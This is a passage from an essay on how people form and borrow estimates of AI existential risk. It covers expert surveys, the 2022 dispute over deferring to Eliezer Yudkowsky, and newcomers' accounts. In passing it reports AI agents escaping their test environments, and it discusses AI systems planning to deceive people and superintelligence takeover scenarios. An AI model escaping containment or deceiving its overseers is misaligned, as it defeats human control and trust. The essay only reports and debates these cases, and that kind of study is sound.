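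There is good reason to suspect that these experts' estimates are too low, because they have underestimated AI before. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave it 2.3% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI reached that level in July 2025. The Institute has since concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

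The table shows roughly how much this matters. If the experts had to assume rapid progress, with AI that matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, their median for 2100 would be 10% instead of 5%. Correcting their view of AI's speed would thus double their estimate but leave it far below 95%. A much higher estimate requires believing that they are also wrong about what very capable AI would do, and an olympiad medal is weak evidence about that. Still, the result should somewhat reduce the superforecasters' authority, because it favoured the experts by a ratio of 8.6 to 2.3, nearly 4 to 1, on a question about the technology the two groups disagree over.

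### Panels of people who were already worried

The highest medians come from people who work on AI risk. In February 2026, 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leaders in the field, estimated the probability of extinction or permanent human disempowerment by 2100. Their median was 25%, their mean was 34%, and the answers ranged from 5% to 95%. A meeting about existential risk attracts people who think the risk is high, but the attendees may also know more about it than anybody else. The survey can't show how much each of these explains the high estimates.

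Some collections of expert interviews look like panels but don't try to sample experts representatively. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes a set of video interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risk, with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies. One puts the chance of extinction at about 50% and another at 10% or more. Palisade discloses that it found people through its own contacts and that safety teams are over-represented. A newcomer who watches all 12 videos may well assume that these views are typical of insiders, even though the interviewees are the ones who most wanted to speak.

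### Whom people defer to

None of these surveys asked where people got their estimates. The AI governance researcher Sam Clarke came closest in October 2022, when he asked readers of the EA Forum and LessWrong whom they deferred to on AI timelines, meaning forecasts of when AI will reach some very advanced level. They could name up to three people, including themselves, and 91 readers replied.

The two most common answers were the respondents themselves and Ajeya Cotra, who had written a long report on timelines for the funder Open Philanthropy. Each came up at least twice as often as any other name. Christiano, Yudkowsky, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo came next, again well ahead of everybody else. So a handful of people supplied much of this community's opinion about timelines. Karnofsky had relied heavily on Cotra's report in his own writing,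 so a reader who deferred to both would have counted some of her work twice.

Clarke's survey is the best direct evidence that people in the community borrow estimates from a few prominent figures, but Yudkowsky, the most pessimistic of them, was in the second group, well behind Cotra. The 91 respondents are a poor sample because they chose to answer a survey about deference. Clarke also counted the names they gave without measuring how far each respondent had moved towards those people's estimates. Respondents who said they deferred to themselves may also have based their views on Cotra's report.

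People's AI timelines are a poor guide to their estimates of catastrophe risk. Among the 59 summit attendees, those who expected human-level AI sooner tended to give a higher risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, so dates explain about 6% of the variation in risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert, but superforecasters put the risk of catastrophe lower. A newcomer could easily take her dates from Cotra, who had published a detailed model, and her p(doom) from Yudkowsky, who had argued most forcefully about what happens after human-level AI arrives.

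Estimates also cluster by workplace, which may be a sign of borrowing. *Existential risk from AI survey results* covers 44 people who worked on long-term AI risk in 2021. As one reader had predicted, staff at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave much higher estimates than the others. They might have borrowed his estimate, understood his arguments better than outsiders do, or applied for jobs there because they already agreed with him.

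None of these surveys has the before-and-after estimates that could distinguish between these explanations. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) resurveyed some of the researchers who had answered in 2016, which its authors believed nobody had done before for forecasts of AI progress. The Institute also questions many of the same people on its panel repeatedly. But all of these people were already established experts or forecasters when they were first surveyed. If Lena joined an AI safety group and raised her estimate from 10% to 60%, none of these surveys would have a record of her original estimate.

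## The dispute over deferring to Eliezer Yudkowsky

In 2022, people in AI safety argued at length about whether newcomers were deferring too much to one pessimist, Eliezer Yudkowsky. The argument began with his April 1 LessWrong post, usually known as "Death with Dignity".

### "Death with Dignity"

The title announced a new strategy for Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky wrote that humanity wasn't going to solve the problem of aligning AI, or even try very hard. He said doubling the chance of survival would only take it "from 0% to 0%". Because he thought survival was out of reach, he suggested helping humanity die with slightly more dignity.

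Yudkowsky measured dignity by humanity's log-odds of survival. Doubling the odds from 1:1,000 to 2:1,000 therefore adds as much dignity as doubling them from 1:1 to 2:1, even though the first raises the chance of survival by about 0.1 percentage points and the second by about 17. This gave people a reason to keep working when success looked hopeless. He spent much of the post warning against what people might do in desperation. He told readers not to lie about how much hope there was, break ethical rules for schemes that wouldn't work anyway, or pretend that an unlikely plan would succeed because the alternative was death.

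Yudkowsky's 2022 post "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" gives little argument for near-certain doom, and little in it would persuade a reader who doubted its claims. Yudkowsky dismissed Paul Christiano's proposals as having no chance of working in time. He thought Chris Olah's research on what happens inside neural networks might at best help somebody at an AI company give a speculative warning that a system was planning to deceive people. He expected managers to carry on anyway, because the warning would be uncertain and their competitors would be close behind.

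He gave his fuller reasons elsewhere, in long conversations with other researchers that MIRI published in late 2021 and in *AGI Ruin*, which he published in June 2022. In *AGI Ruin*, he pointed out that researchers used a complicated function in neural networks for decades before they found that a very simple one, which replaces negative numbers with zero, works much better. Yudkowsky thought that alignment might have simple solutions too, and that people could find them with a hundred years and unlimited attempts, but he expected them to get neither.

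The April post's date confused people. Near the end, an imaginary reader asks whether it is all an April Fool's joke, and Yudkowsky replies, "Why, of course!" A colleague at MIRI later explained, in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares approved, that only the title and that answer were jokes, though the zeros weren't literal either. The colleague added that MIRI's researchers didn't all think survival was so unlikely. In a survey the year before, five of them had answered one question about the risk from AI with 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%.

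Another imaginary reader asks for somebody to just tell him what to believe. Yudkowsky answers that many effective altruists think it wrong to believe one person without also weighing other people's opinions. His tone is sarcastic, but he wasn't asking people to copy his estimate.

The post drew more than 500 comments on LessWrong. One reader said it had brought them to tears, and another that seeing so many votes for it made them feel they were going crazy. At least two said they had decided to work on alignment because they could no longer leave it to the experts. Others objected to the attitude more than to the forecast. Ladish, in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, took it as given that humanity was very likely doomed and that people should maximise the log-odds of survival. He disagreed that "dying with dignity" was the right mindset for doing so, since he found it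 demotivating and depressing. (In card games, a player's outs are the cards that could still win.)

### Garfinkel's reply

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, thought the post had frightened people more than it should have. His *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* appeared on the EA Forum in June 2022. He still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low to middle single-digit percentages, which he called extremely high. He recommended reading Yudkowsky's arguments, but thought people should give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than that of anyone else who was smart and had thought about AI risk for a long time.

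He argued that an exaggerated p(doom) does harm because it could lead funders and people choosing careers to neglect other dangers, make members of the community anxious and isolated, and make outsiders see the group as a cult. He worried most about new members, who are especially likely to defer to well-known people and may not know how much opinions differ.

Garfinkel's main evidence was a list of Yudkowsky's predictions. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) to arrive suddenly, "no later than 2010" by his own guess, and to cause human extinction by default. According to Garfinkel, this belief was a large part of the reason for founding the institute that became MIRI. Its founders hoped to build a friendly superintelligence before anybody could misuse nanotechnology.

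In 2001, the institute expected its own AI to surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. It was also developing a programming language called Flare to build the AI, and promised in the documentation that Flare would solve problems no other language realistically could. The institute did not produce such an AI, and Flare did not revolutionize programming.

Garfinkel's next example was Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, in which Yudkowsky described the scenario he thought most typical. A small team working in a basement has a few deep insights and writes an AI clever enough to reprogram itself. The AI improves rapidly and soon transforms or takes over the world, which AI had barely affected until then. This is an extreme version of what people in AI safety call a fast takeoff. Hanson thought Yudkowsky underrated the importance of computing power and of what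 a system has to learn, which today would mean its data.

Yudkowsky argued that the human genome takes up less than a gigabyte, so the design of an intelligent mind can't be very long. He also argued that a small change in brain design had put humans far ahead of chimpanzees. Garfinkel thought these facts were much too weak to support the scenario. A short program can still need enormous computing power to do anything intelligent.

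Two further examples were about confidence in arguments. Yudkowsky has recalled putting the risk at around 50% in the early 2010s, when, in Garfinkel's opinion, the published case still had large gaps and relied on a sudden takeoff. Yudkowsky had also relied on coherence arguments. According to these arguments, someone with inconsistent preferences can lose money through a series of trades they agreed to, so a very capable AI should have consistent preferences and act as if it were maximising something. Critics, including the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, replied that almost any behaviour maximises something, so this alone doesn't mean an AI would pursue dangerous goals.

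Garfinkel complained that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken this record into account. He thought the examples together showed that Yudkowsky tended to express dramatic views with too much confidence.

### Was the reaction deference?

In reflections he added after the discussion, Garfinkel argued that the April post showed how much people defer to Yudkowsky, because it had a large effect without making any substantial new argument. He couldn't imagine a similar post by someone else having nearly as much effect.

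This is plausible but not conclusive, since readers can react strongly without changing their estimates. Many comments were about the framing, the ethics, the effect on mental health or the damage to the community's reputation. A reader who already put p(doom) at 70% could have found the post upsetting and stayed at 70%. An unknown author would also have had less impact even if nobody deferred to anyone, because people use names to decide what to read.

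Some readers may have been reacting to arguments they already knew. One commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky had written hundreds of thousands of words on the difficulty of alignment in conversations over the preceding months, and argued that deference alone did not explain why people took him seriously. Another doubted that many people with similar views had read those conversations, which were long and badly organised and had no summaries. People can also combine argument with deference, by reading the arguments on both sides and then relying on Yudkowsky to tell them how strong each one is.

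Readers may also have treated the post as news about what a well-informed person had concluded. If a volcanologist who has watched one volcano for twenty years moves her family away, her neighbours can sensibly defer to her even if she doesn't explain. This explanation is compatible with Garfinkel's claim about deference and challenges only the suggestion that there was too much of it. It works best for readers who hadn't been paying attention, because Yudkowsky had said much the same in a widely read post in November 2021, which also used the word "dignity". Readers who already knew his view shouldn't have become more alarmed when he repeated it.

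Nobody seems to have asked readers for their estimates before and after April 1, so the reaction can't show how much anyone's estimate changed. It is good evidence that Yudkowsky could command attention and moderate evidence that many people borrowed their estimates from him.

There is even less evidence for Garfinkel's claim that newcomers didn't know about the failed predictions. He had heard anecdotes that worried him. In the comments, one newcomer said they hadn't known of such glaring mistakes and had assumed that people didn't challenge Yudkowsky because they revered him as a founder of the field. The commenter also wrote of confident predictions of doom "within the next 10 years", a deadline that doesn't appear in "Death with Dignity".

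### Objections to the list

The longest criticism was that the examples were unfairly selected. One commenter compared the two oldest to someone's high school essays and said that he could write a more damaging post about any other leading figure in effective altruism. Yudkowsky tells readers on his website to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. He had also called the prediction about his institute's AI "only a guess" and warned that it depended on funding. The commenter thought that Yudkowsky was right about most of the later examples and so could hardly be expected to apologise for them.

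A prediction stays on someone's record after they disavow it, but it matters whether they learned from it. Garfinkel's complaint on this point was too strong. In an essay from late 2021, Yudkowsky quoted some of his own 1999 forecasts, including a nanotechnology war before 2015, and treated them as plainly wrong. The quotes appeared in a joking dialogue, and he objected to drawing large lessons from a teenager's mistakes. He also said in the essay that he avoided turning his intuitions about when advanced AI will arrive into probabilities, because he feared the numbers would be worse than the intuitions. People who borrow numbers from him should probably take that fear seriously.

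Garfinkel rejected the comparison with school essays because few 20-year-olds decide that a technology is likely to kill everybody within about a decade and help found an organisation to deal with it. He also thought Yudkowsky's old belief was strikingly similar to his current one. Another commenter replied that someone who acts on an alarming belief deserves more credit than someone who holds it and does nothing. That may be true of Yudkowsky's character, but it doesn't make his forecast any better.

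Garfinkel had said from the start that his examples were cherry-picked and that there was about a 50% chance he would need to correct something. He later explained that he had read old papers and mailing lists years earlier and formed the impression that some dramatic belief guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career. He picked the examples that came to mind and called them cherry-picked because he couldn't show that they were representative. He also conceded that he might drop the example about coherence arguments, since Yudkowsky's meaning could be read more favourably, and that he hadn't properly supported his main thesis. He had listed evidence against Yudkowsky's reliability without weighing it against the evidence in favour, such as Yudkowsky's many years of work on the subject.

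He still maintained that deference to Yudkowsky significantly influenced the community, that influential thinkers' records should be open to public discussion, and that Yudkowsky's record suggested a substantial bias towards drama and overconfidence. A critic fairly objected that the only two clear failures came from the same early stage of Yudkowsky's career. Those failures show how Yudkowsky thought at about 20, but the claim that he still thought that way at 42 depends on disputed examples.

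### Good ideas and good probabilities

Richard Ngo agreed with Garfinkel that some people relied too heavily on Yudkowsky's views and that Yudkowsky tended to be overconfident. But he voted against the post and called its advice on deference "transparently false". He wrote that Yudkowsky was among the best thinkers in the world on a very hard subject, and that a mixed record comes with entering a new field. He added that many people have no embarrassing predictions because they have never made a big claim.

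Ngo also warned that this way of keeping score favours people who repeat the consensus. Someone who reports an all-things-considered credence has already adjusted it towards other people's views, so they rarely look foolish, while someone who reports an independent impression will sometimes be wildly wrong in public. If people trust whoever has avoided embarrassment, they may ignore whoever came up with the ideas.

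Garfinkel answered that Ngo was defending a different claim. He didn't deny that Yudkowsky is unusually innovative, but he considered that a separate question from whether Yudkowsky's probabilities deserve unusual weight. He later used the theory that covid escaped from a laboratory as a comparison. The first person to take the theory seriously, when others dismissed it, isn't necessarily the best judge today of whether it is true. Pioneers may become attached to their theories, and some people are early only because they became confident before the evidence justified it.

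A person can be a good source of ideas and a poor source of probabilities. Suppose a researcher makes ten bold, new claims and gives each a 90% chance, and six turn out to be true. A cautious colleague says only what everybody already knows, gives each statement 98%, and is right 98% of the time. He is well calibrated, meaning that his statements turn out to be true about as often as his probabilities imply, and she isn't. But their field has learned six new things from her and nothing from him. Her work is therefore a good place to find ideas to investigate, but her "90%" is better read as about 60%.

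Nobody can work out that correction properly for Yudkowsky, because too few of his important claims have been settled. Ngo suggested assuming, for illustration, that Yudkowsky was overconfident by a factor of two. That would reduce an estimate of 95% to about 48%, still far above the 25% median of the most worried panel in the surveys. Another commenter thought Yudkowsky had been the best person in the world to listen to about AI risk from about 2004 to 2014, but still advised people to move towards his estimates without adopting them, and to think "we're probably doomed" but not "99% chance of doom".

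Ngo's own evidence for Yudkowsky was that the effective altruism community had moved strongly toward Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade. This is good evidence if people moved because they had examined the arguments, but if they moved because they trusted him, counting it as support would be double counting. The same problem arises with Soares. One commenter said people should pay more attention to Soares having reached roughly the same p(doom), since he entered the field much later and is just as capable. Another replied that MIRI was unlikely to have chosen a leader who disagreed.

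The two sides also disagreed about how much the exact probability matters. Ngo thought people mainly need help deciding which ideas to take seriously. Shah replied that this was true for researchers but not for people who have to make decisions now. If there is a 99.99% chance that AI will kill everybody, preventing a pandemic that would otherwise wipe out humanity makes a lasting difference in only one future in 10,000, compared with half of futures if the chance is 50%. Somebody dividing money between AI safety and pandemic prevention would act very differently depending on whom they believed.

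Even specialists debating how far to trust Yudkowsky's estimate weren't sure what it was. Shah had heard the figure of 99.99% second-hand. Ngo guessed that the real estimate was around 95%, and that the higher one left out "miracles", meaning ways Yudkowsky's picture of the problem might turn out too pessimistic. At 95%, pandemic prevention would be worth a twentieth of its value in a world without AI risk, which is 500 times as much as at 99.99%.

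Ngo also objected to Shah's example on the grounds that someone who borrows Yudkowsky's estimate of the danger should also consider his belief that money could do very little about it. Together, the two beliefs might not favour spending more on AI. Ngo later worked out a method for making decisions with several worldviews at once. His objection is a good reason not to take a single number out of somebody's system of beliefs, but a newcomer is usually closer to Shah's decision-maker than to Ngo's researcher. Lena doesn't need a new theory of alignment. If she is deciding whether to keep paying into a pension, it matters a great deal whether the chance that AI kills her before she retires is 5% or 95%, and she can't tell which is closer from Yudkowsky's originality.

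### Yudkowsky's record up to October 2026

MIRI has changed course more than once. In December 2020, Soares wrote that the research push it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed", and MIRI repeated this in a later account of its strategy. This counts against the idea that Yudkowsky's circle never admits mistakes, though the failure is also what one would expect if alignment is as hard as he says.

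In April 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that getting people to listen wasn't the main problem, because if the most careful companies held back, a less careful one would destroy the world about a year later. Two years later, MIRI (2024) announced that its top priority was now communicating with the public and changing policy. Its leaders had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time but relatively more hopeful that governments could agree to halt the development of the most advanced AI for a very long time. Yudkowsky and Soares's September 2025 book makes this case to the general public. Anyone who adopted the pessimism of "Death with Dignity" and hasn't checked since is missing this increased hope for an agreement between governments.

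| Claim | Year | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology arrives by about 2010 and causes extinction by default | 1999 | Wrong |
| His institute builds AI that surpasses humans, probably around 2008 or 2010 | 2001 | Wrong |
| A small team with little computing power makes the decisive advance | 2008 | Much weaker |
| A sufficiently capable AI then improves itself extremely fast | 2008 | Open |
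| At least a 16% chance of AI reaching gold level at the mathematical olympiad by 2025 | 2021 | Happened |
| People fail to align superintelligence in time, and it kills everyone | 2022 | Open |

Events so far have not matched Yudkowsky's basement scenario. The leading systems of 2026 come from large companies with enormous data centres, and AI was already affecting the economy before anybody built a superintelligence. Garfinkel thought that Hanson's side of the debate fitted the evidence better, though Hanson had praised a project to build AI from hand-written facts, which turned out to be a dead end. But Yudkowsky's scenario combined several claims, and being wrong about the basement doesn't settle how fast the last stage would be. An AI that needed a vast data centre could still improve very quickly once it could do its designers' work.

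The olympiad forecast is one of the few that allow a numerical comparison. In late 2021, Yudkowsky gave AI at least a 16% chance of success, while Christiano, who expected smoother progress, gave it 8%. AI succeeded, which favours Yudkowsky by at least 2 to 1. His estimate was also about seven times that of the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. This is only one question, and he didn't say that success was likely, but it counts against the idea that his forecasts are always worse than those of more cautious people.

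The recent incidents of AI agents escaping their test environments fit Yudkowsky's long-standing warning that developers wouldn't be able to control very capable systems. But they are only weak evidence for his view over that of the superforecasters, who also expect serious accidents.

People most often borrow the last claim in the table. "Death with Dignity" gave no deadline, and nobody has yet built the superintelligence that the book warns about, so events up to October 2026 provide almost no evidence about whether Yudkowsky is right.

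## First-person accounts from newcomers and close-knit communities

Garfinkel and his critics argued about how newcomers form their views, but few newcomers took part. Some newcomers have described elsewhere how they came to worry about AI, or failed to. Survey researchers rarely ask people where their estimates came from, so these accounts are among the few sources on the question.

### Neel Nanda's attempt to settle everything himself

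Neel Nanda, in *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety*, recalls a piece of advice that he found incredibly stressful. As he was getting into the field, people told him to form an "inside view". In AI safety, this means a position that someone has reasoned out from their own model of how AI might cause or avoid catastrophe. It demands more than an independent impression, which can be a hunch. (Forecasters use the term differently, for a judgment based on the details of a case instead of on how often similar things have happened.)

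Nanda thought he had to work out for himself, before he graduated, whether AI was a real danger and which research would help most, in case he took the wrong job. Working on something because smart people recommended it seemed bad and low-status to him. But the smart people contradicted each other, so he would have to succeed where most of them must have gone wrong. He began to avoid the subject and almost gave up on the field. He had an easy alternative in finance, which he already knew he would enjoy.

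Learning that he could try the work before making up his mind helped Nanda. He took a year out and did three AI safety internships, knowing that he could still go into finance afterwards. An OpenAI researcher told him that he too had started without clear views and had formed them gradually on the job. Nanda then joined Anthropic to study what happens inside neural networks, though he wasn't sure it was the best option. After more than a year of full-time research, he was still very confused about some questions and deferred to other people on them.

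His reasons for worrying did become more detailed. At first he thought AI was scary because intelligence matters and smart people were concerned. Later he could explain how training might produce a system with a goal its developers hadn't intended, and why that system might seek power. But he points out that he still took several steps of this explanation on trust, including the claim that anybody will build such a system.

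So even a professional's inside view can rely heavily on other people's judgments, and telling an anxious person to think for themselves can do harm. Nanda stayed in the field, but people who left because of the same advice are unlikely to write about how they formed their views, so it is hard to say how often the advice does harm.

### Four years without an opinion

*How I failed to form views on AI safety* (2022) is by Ada-Maaria, a Finnish data scientist who joined a local effective altruism group in 2018. She liked the group but found its worry about AI strange, because she built AI systems for a living and knew how little they could do.

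She found reasons not to have an opinion instead of disagreeing. First she said she didn't know enough. Then she decided she wasn't talented enough to work on AI risk, so her opinion didn't matter. Later she told herself that other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, were much more likely, until she noticed that she only believed in the dangers she knew nothing about.

Meanwhile, other people were borrowing what they took to be her opinion, though she hadn't made up her mind. One of them told her that they now took AI risk less seriously because she knew about AI and didn't seem to think the risk was important. This is as clear a case of deference as any in these accounts.

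In 2021 she decided to read about the subject until she understood her friends. *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, made her take the risk less seriously, partly because of a passage about learning values from AIs that aliens might have built in other universes. She preferred *Human Compatible*, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which persuaded her that there were meaningful ways to approach the problem. She also took an online course in AI safety. By the end, she could explain why we shouldn't assume that a very intelligent AI would do what we really meant, but she still couldn't say whether she agreed with her friends.

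After each course meeting, she felt relieved that nobody had noticed anything. She realised she had been taking part as an "AI safety compatible" version of herself, who used the right jargon and talked about the problem as something "we" should work on. When she learned something in a discussion, only this version's views changed, and she found it hard to access her own views.

If her friends were right about AI, nearly everyone who had taught her about it was wrong, but if they were wrong, effective altruism had made an enormous mistake and she might have to leave a movement she loved. Eventually she asked her friends whether they would still be friends with her if she decided to treat AI risk as unimportant. They said they would, and she concluded that the expectation she was struggling with was mostly her own. In the comments, though, she said she felt pressure to conform, even though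 she also felt that the movement welcomed different views.

This pressure changed what she said more than what she believed. Someone listening to her in a meeting might have thought she was convinced. If other doubters behave the same way, a newcomer will see more agreement than there is.

She also had trouble finding out what she was supposed to agree with. When she once asked at a meeting why people believed safe AI could be built, a friend took her to mean that AI would destroy humanity within decades and that nobody could prevent it, which was not at all what she thought. Whether safe AI is possible, whether dangerous AI is coming and whether it will kill everyone are separate questions, but people often talk as if a person must accept or reject all of these claims together.

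One reader who called himself convinced of the risk estimated each step separately. He gave a 50% chance that AI as capable as people arrives within a hundred years, a 70% chance that it leads to superintelligence, and a 40% chance that superintelligence then destroys humanity. These guesses, which he admitted were "not based on much", multiply to 14%. His example is useful to anyone who feels pressure to be convinced too, because it shows that a convinced person can still think humanity will very probably survive.

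### People who say they borrowed

Some people who replied to Ada-Maaria described their own deference. One of them, Caleb, was introduced to the subject by *Superintelligence* and accepted its arguments almost immediately. The more he learned, the less he felt he had reasoned views about when advanced AI would arrive or which research mattered most. He realised that he pretty much used the weighted average of the opinions of people he respected in effective altruism, which seemed to him "kind of bad".

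Another reader's own model gave about a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next century, if nothing else caused one first. This reader acted as if the risk were higher because many intelligent people thought it was. Aird recommends something close to this, though the approach risks double counting if those people have deferred to each other.

A blogger who debated AI risk with the podcaster Liron Shapira in 2025 admitted that he had got his p(doom) "mostly through vibes", and tried to derive a better one. He put probabilities on the ways humanity might escape, such as AI taking longer than expected or turning out to be safe by default, and was left with a 30.63% chance of doom by 2040. He then multiplied this by 0.75 because earlier predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters consider the risk low, and by 0.6 because AI developers and government officials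 don't behave as if they expect to die. The result was 2.76%.

The method has a mistake, because factors like these should multiply the odds, not the probability. Odds of 0.3063 to 0.6937 are about 0.44. Multiplying by 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.09, gives about 0.04, which is a probability of 3.8%. Correcting the mistake makes little practical difference, but the adjustments themselves matter a lot. He had set out to reason his way to a number, but two of the three adjustments defer to what other people think, and those two account for most of the drop to under 4%. Without them, he would have ended up at about 25%.

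Before he started, he had also believed the answer was between 1% and 5%, and he conceded that finishing in the middle of that range was a warning sign. One reader suspected he would have picked different factors if his argument had led to a different answer. Another pointed out that the superforecasters he relied on came from the adversarial collaboration, which had recruited them for their scepticism.

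Frightened people may look for a low number. *An appeal to people who are smarter than me* describes hours spent searching news reports for a sentence saying that most experts did not expect the worst. The writer found none, but took some comfort from the 5% median in the AI Impacts survey, which was far below the estimates of over 50% from the most prominent safety experts. If Lena had reacted this way, her fear would have led her away from the podcast guest's estimate.

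People can also resist arguments about AI risk for reasons unrelated to AI. *Messy personal stuff that affected my cause prioritization* is by someone who read about AI risk on LessWrong in 2011, when she was already dedicated to global health and didn't want another cause to compete with it for resources. She later came to care about AI risk, but describes how she got there as "far from an ideal decision-making process".

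None of these people describes taking a probability from Yudkowsky or any other pessimist. Those who borrowed one took it from an average of people they respected, from superforecasters or from a friend who worked in AI. This is only weak evidence that newcomers rarely borrow from pessimists, because someone who picked up 95% from a podcast and never questioned it would have nothing to write about and may not know that it happened. The people who do write are unusual in that they notice their own motives and are willing to publish thousands of words about being confused, and they have often spent years around effective altruism. Their accounts are good evidence that people borrow opinions about AI risk, in both directions, and that some feel uneasy about it. To learn how common borrowing is, researchers would have to ask people who had no plans to write about it.

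### Whether worried people make each other worse

Caleb and the blogger were deferring to other people's judgment. *Consider chilling out in 2028* (Valentine, 2025) suggests that a close community can also spread a feeling that its members then mistake for a judgment. Valentine, who joined the community around LessWrong in 2011, compares its talk about AI to a Shepard tone, an audio illusion in which a repeating sound seems to rise forever.

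He asks readers to suppose that many very clever people carry a distress from so early in infancy that they have no words for it and experience it as a fact about the world. When one of them describes a horrifying future and the others agree that it is horrifying, the speaker feels partly heard. But this doesn't relieve the original distress, so it comes back, and the next description has to be worse. To the group, this looks like intelligent people finding more and more reasons to be afraid. Their agreement feels like evidence, although they might have reached it even if the danger were not that great.

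Valentine's best guess is that people are exaggerating a real danger, and he had preordered Yudkowsky and Soares's book. His more general claim is that frightening predictions spread partly because they are frightening, and he isn't attached to the part about infancy. He proposed that if the situation in January 2028 felt much as it had in 2025, the community should stop and reconsider its focus on doom.

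He also argues that a convincing case for doom can't settle whether this is happening, since a frightened group would find its own arguments convincing anyway. That gives members a fair reason to distrust how convinced they feel, but a reader who isn't frightened can still check the arguments. As one commenter pointed out, AI could be dangerous whether or not the people warning about it are terrified. Learning that fear had distorted their reasoning would make us less certain how large the risk is, but it wouldn't show that the risk is small.

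Another commenter called the theory Bulverism, C. S. Lewis's name for explaining why somebody is wrong without first showing that they are. A third said that the danger of building superintelligence without reliable ways to shape its behaviour doesn't depend on whether Hinton or Russell was held as a baby. This is a strong objection to using the theory to explain all worry about AI, because people with no connection to LessWrong worry too. It is weaker against the claim that one community exaggerates, because Hinton's public range of 10 to 20% doesn't show that a member whose estimate is 95% isn't exaggerating.

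Valentine largely accepted that the date was a mistake. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that most people he knew who expected advanced AI soon thought it most likely to arrive between 2032 and 2037, so they would learn little from an uneventful 2028. A delay would also be very weak evidence about how dangerous the AI will be when it arrives.

Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years, said he now expected it about a year later than he had before. Valentine had predicted that dates would slip while people stayed just as alarmed, so the slip alone fits his theory. But Kokotajlo also said the change had been "really nice, psychologically", and someone who needed the alarm to keep rising would not be expected to enjoy a delay.

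Several members didn't recognise themselves in the description. One had worked about as hard as he could since 2015, would do the same if he expected AI to arrive fifteen years later than he does, and wasn't especially gloomy. Another said he tended to relax until an OpenAI announcement made him check whether he had been too optimistic. A commenter who felt more traumatised than most people there expected advanced AI much later than they did. These are only a few people who chose to reply, and Valentine answered that the theory might still describe a majority. One commenter who broadly agreed with him guessed that it fit most people in AI safety, but that a second group was dealing with the problem strategically.

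Members of the discussion often comforted each other. They told each other to rest, and one urged a colleague who sometimes worked 70 hours a week to take all his holiday. Someone else said it had taken about ten years to get over the despair of learning about such risks, along with some other disappointments, but that they were now happier and more useful. In another LessWrong discussion, a 21-year-old who had stopped feeling anxious about doom offered to talk to a poster who hadn't. Nanda's conversation with the OpenAI researcher was also calming. Valentine's cycle of alarm leaves out these exchanges, in which people calmed each other without denying the danger.

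### Separating fear from its possible causes

People can also become more frightened without much influence from others. *Cutting AI safety down to size*, written by someone who moved into the field from other work, says that thinking about AI's abilities every day makes it easy to grow more scared and more certain of doom. The writer still thinks that even a 5% chance of catastrophe would justify a pause in AI development.

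A Londoner who regularly felt hopeless about AI listed several possible causes: reading post after post about doom, the midwinter season, lifelong anxiety, and project funding that had not come through. Outsiders who read such posts have little chance of identifying the cause if the writers themselves can't.

Other commenters on *Consider chilling out in 2028* proposed different motives. One thought that people mainly want company, since a shared fear gives them something in common and a person with unusual beliefs ends up working alone. Another thought that the end of the world is a convenient excuse for ignoring overdue bills and dirty dishes.

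The first two explanations lead to different predictions. If people want company, a member who moves from a gloomy group to a cheerful one should become more optimistic. If early distress is responsible, the member should stay gloomy or leave for another gloomy group.

One commenter suggested measuring members' moods with a standard questionnaire, or their heart rates with smartwatches, to see whether people feel worse once they become convinced. They probably do, but they should feel worse if the danger is real, so this wouldn't tell us much. The commenter's better suggestion was to test whether people who take up something like exercise or meditation become less convinced of the risk. If a treatment unrelated to AI lowers people's p(doom), anxiety was probably keeping it high. Researchers would have to choose at random who gets the treatment first, because people who take up meditation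 on their own initiative may already be changing in other ways. Valentine liked the idea but said he was poorly suited to carry it out.

### Selection or contagion

A community may also be alarmed because people who were already alarmed joined it. After swapping links with her friends for a long time, Ada-Maaria thought to ask what they had read before they were convinced. The most common answer was that they had always known AI risk was important and had started reading for that reason. But she also found three people who had worked with machine learning before getting into AI safety, and all three said that *Superintelligence* had influenced them deeply. All of these answers rely on memory, and people may forget that something they now find obvious wasn't always obvious to them.

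One member of the effective altruism movement has argued that selection continues after people join. In this account, AI safety attracts people who already feel that an AI takeover is urgent. They become senior, decide which research matters and give grants to people who see the world as they do. Some of them assume that anybody who disagrees hasn't engaged with the arguments, reasons badly or can't face the truth. Newcomers then adopt the same outlook. The member said the account was based on vibes from several years of contact with the field. A reader replied that the wider AI safety community was more cautious and also worried about war, pandemics and inequality.

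Selection and contagion should both be stronger if the field is cut off from other people. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, which freed them from academia's baggage but perhaps deprived them of some of its strengths. Outsiders' reactions can add to the separation. *The particular loneliness of believing this is the most* describes how the writer's friends went from interest to disbelief, and then to fear for the writer's state of mind. The writer began to hide the worry from them by softening the message or changing the subject. Ada-Maaria had similarly hidden her doubts from people who were worried, and in both cases the two sides learned less about each other than they could have.

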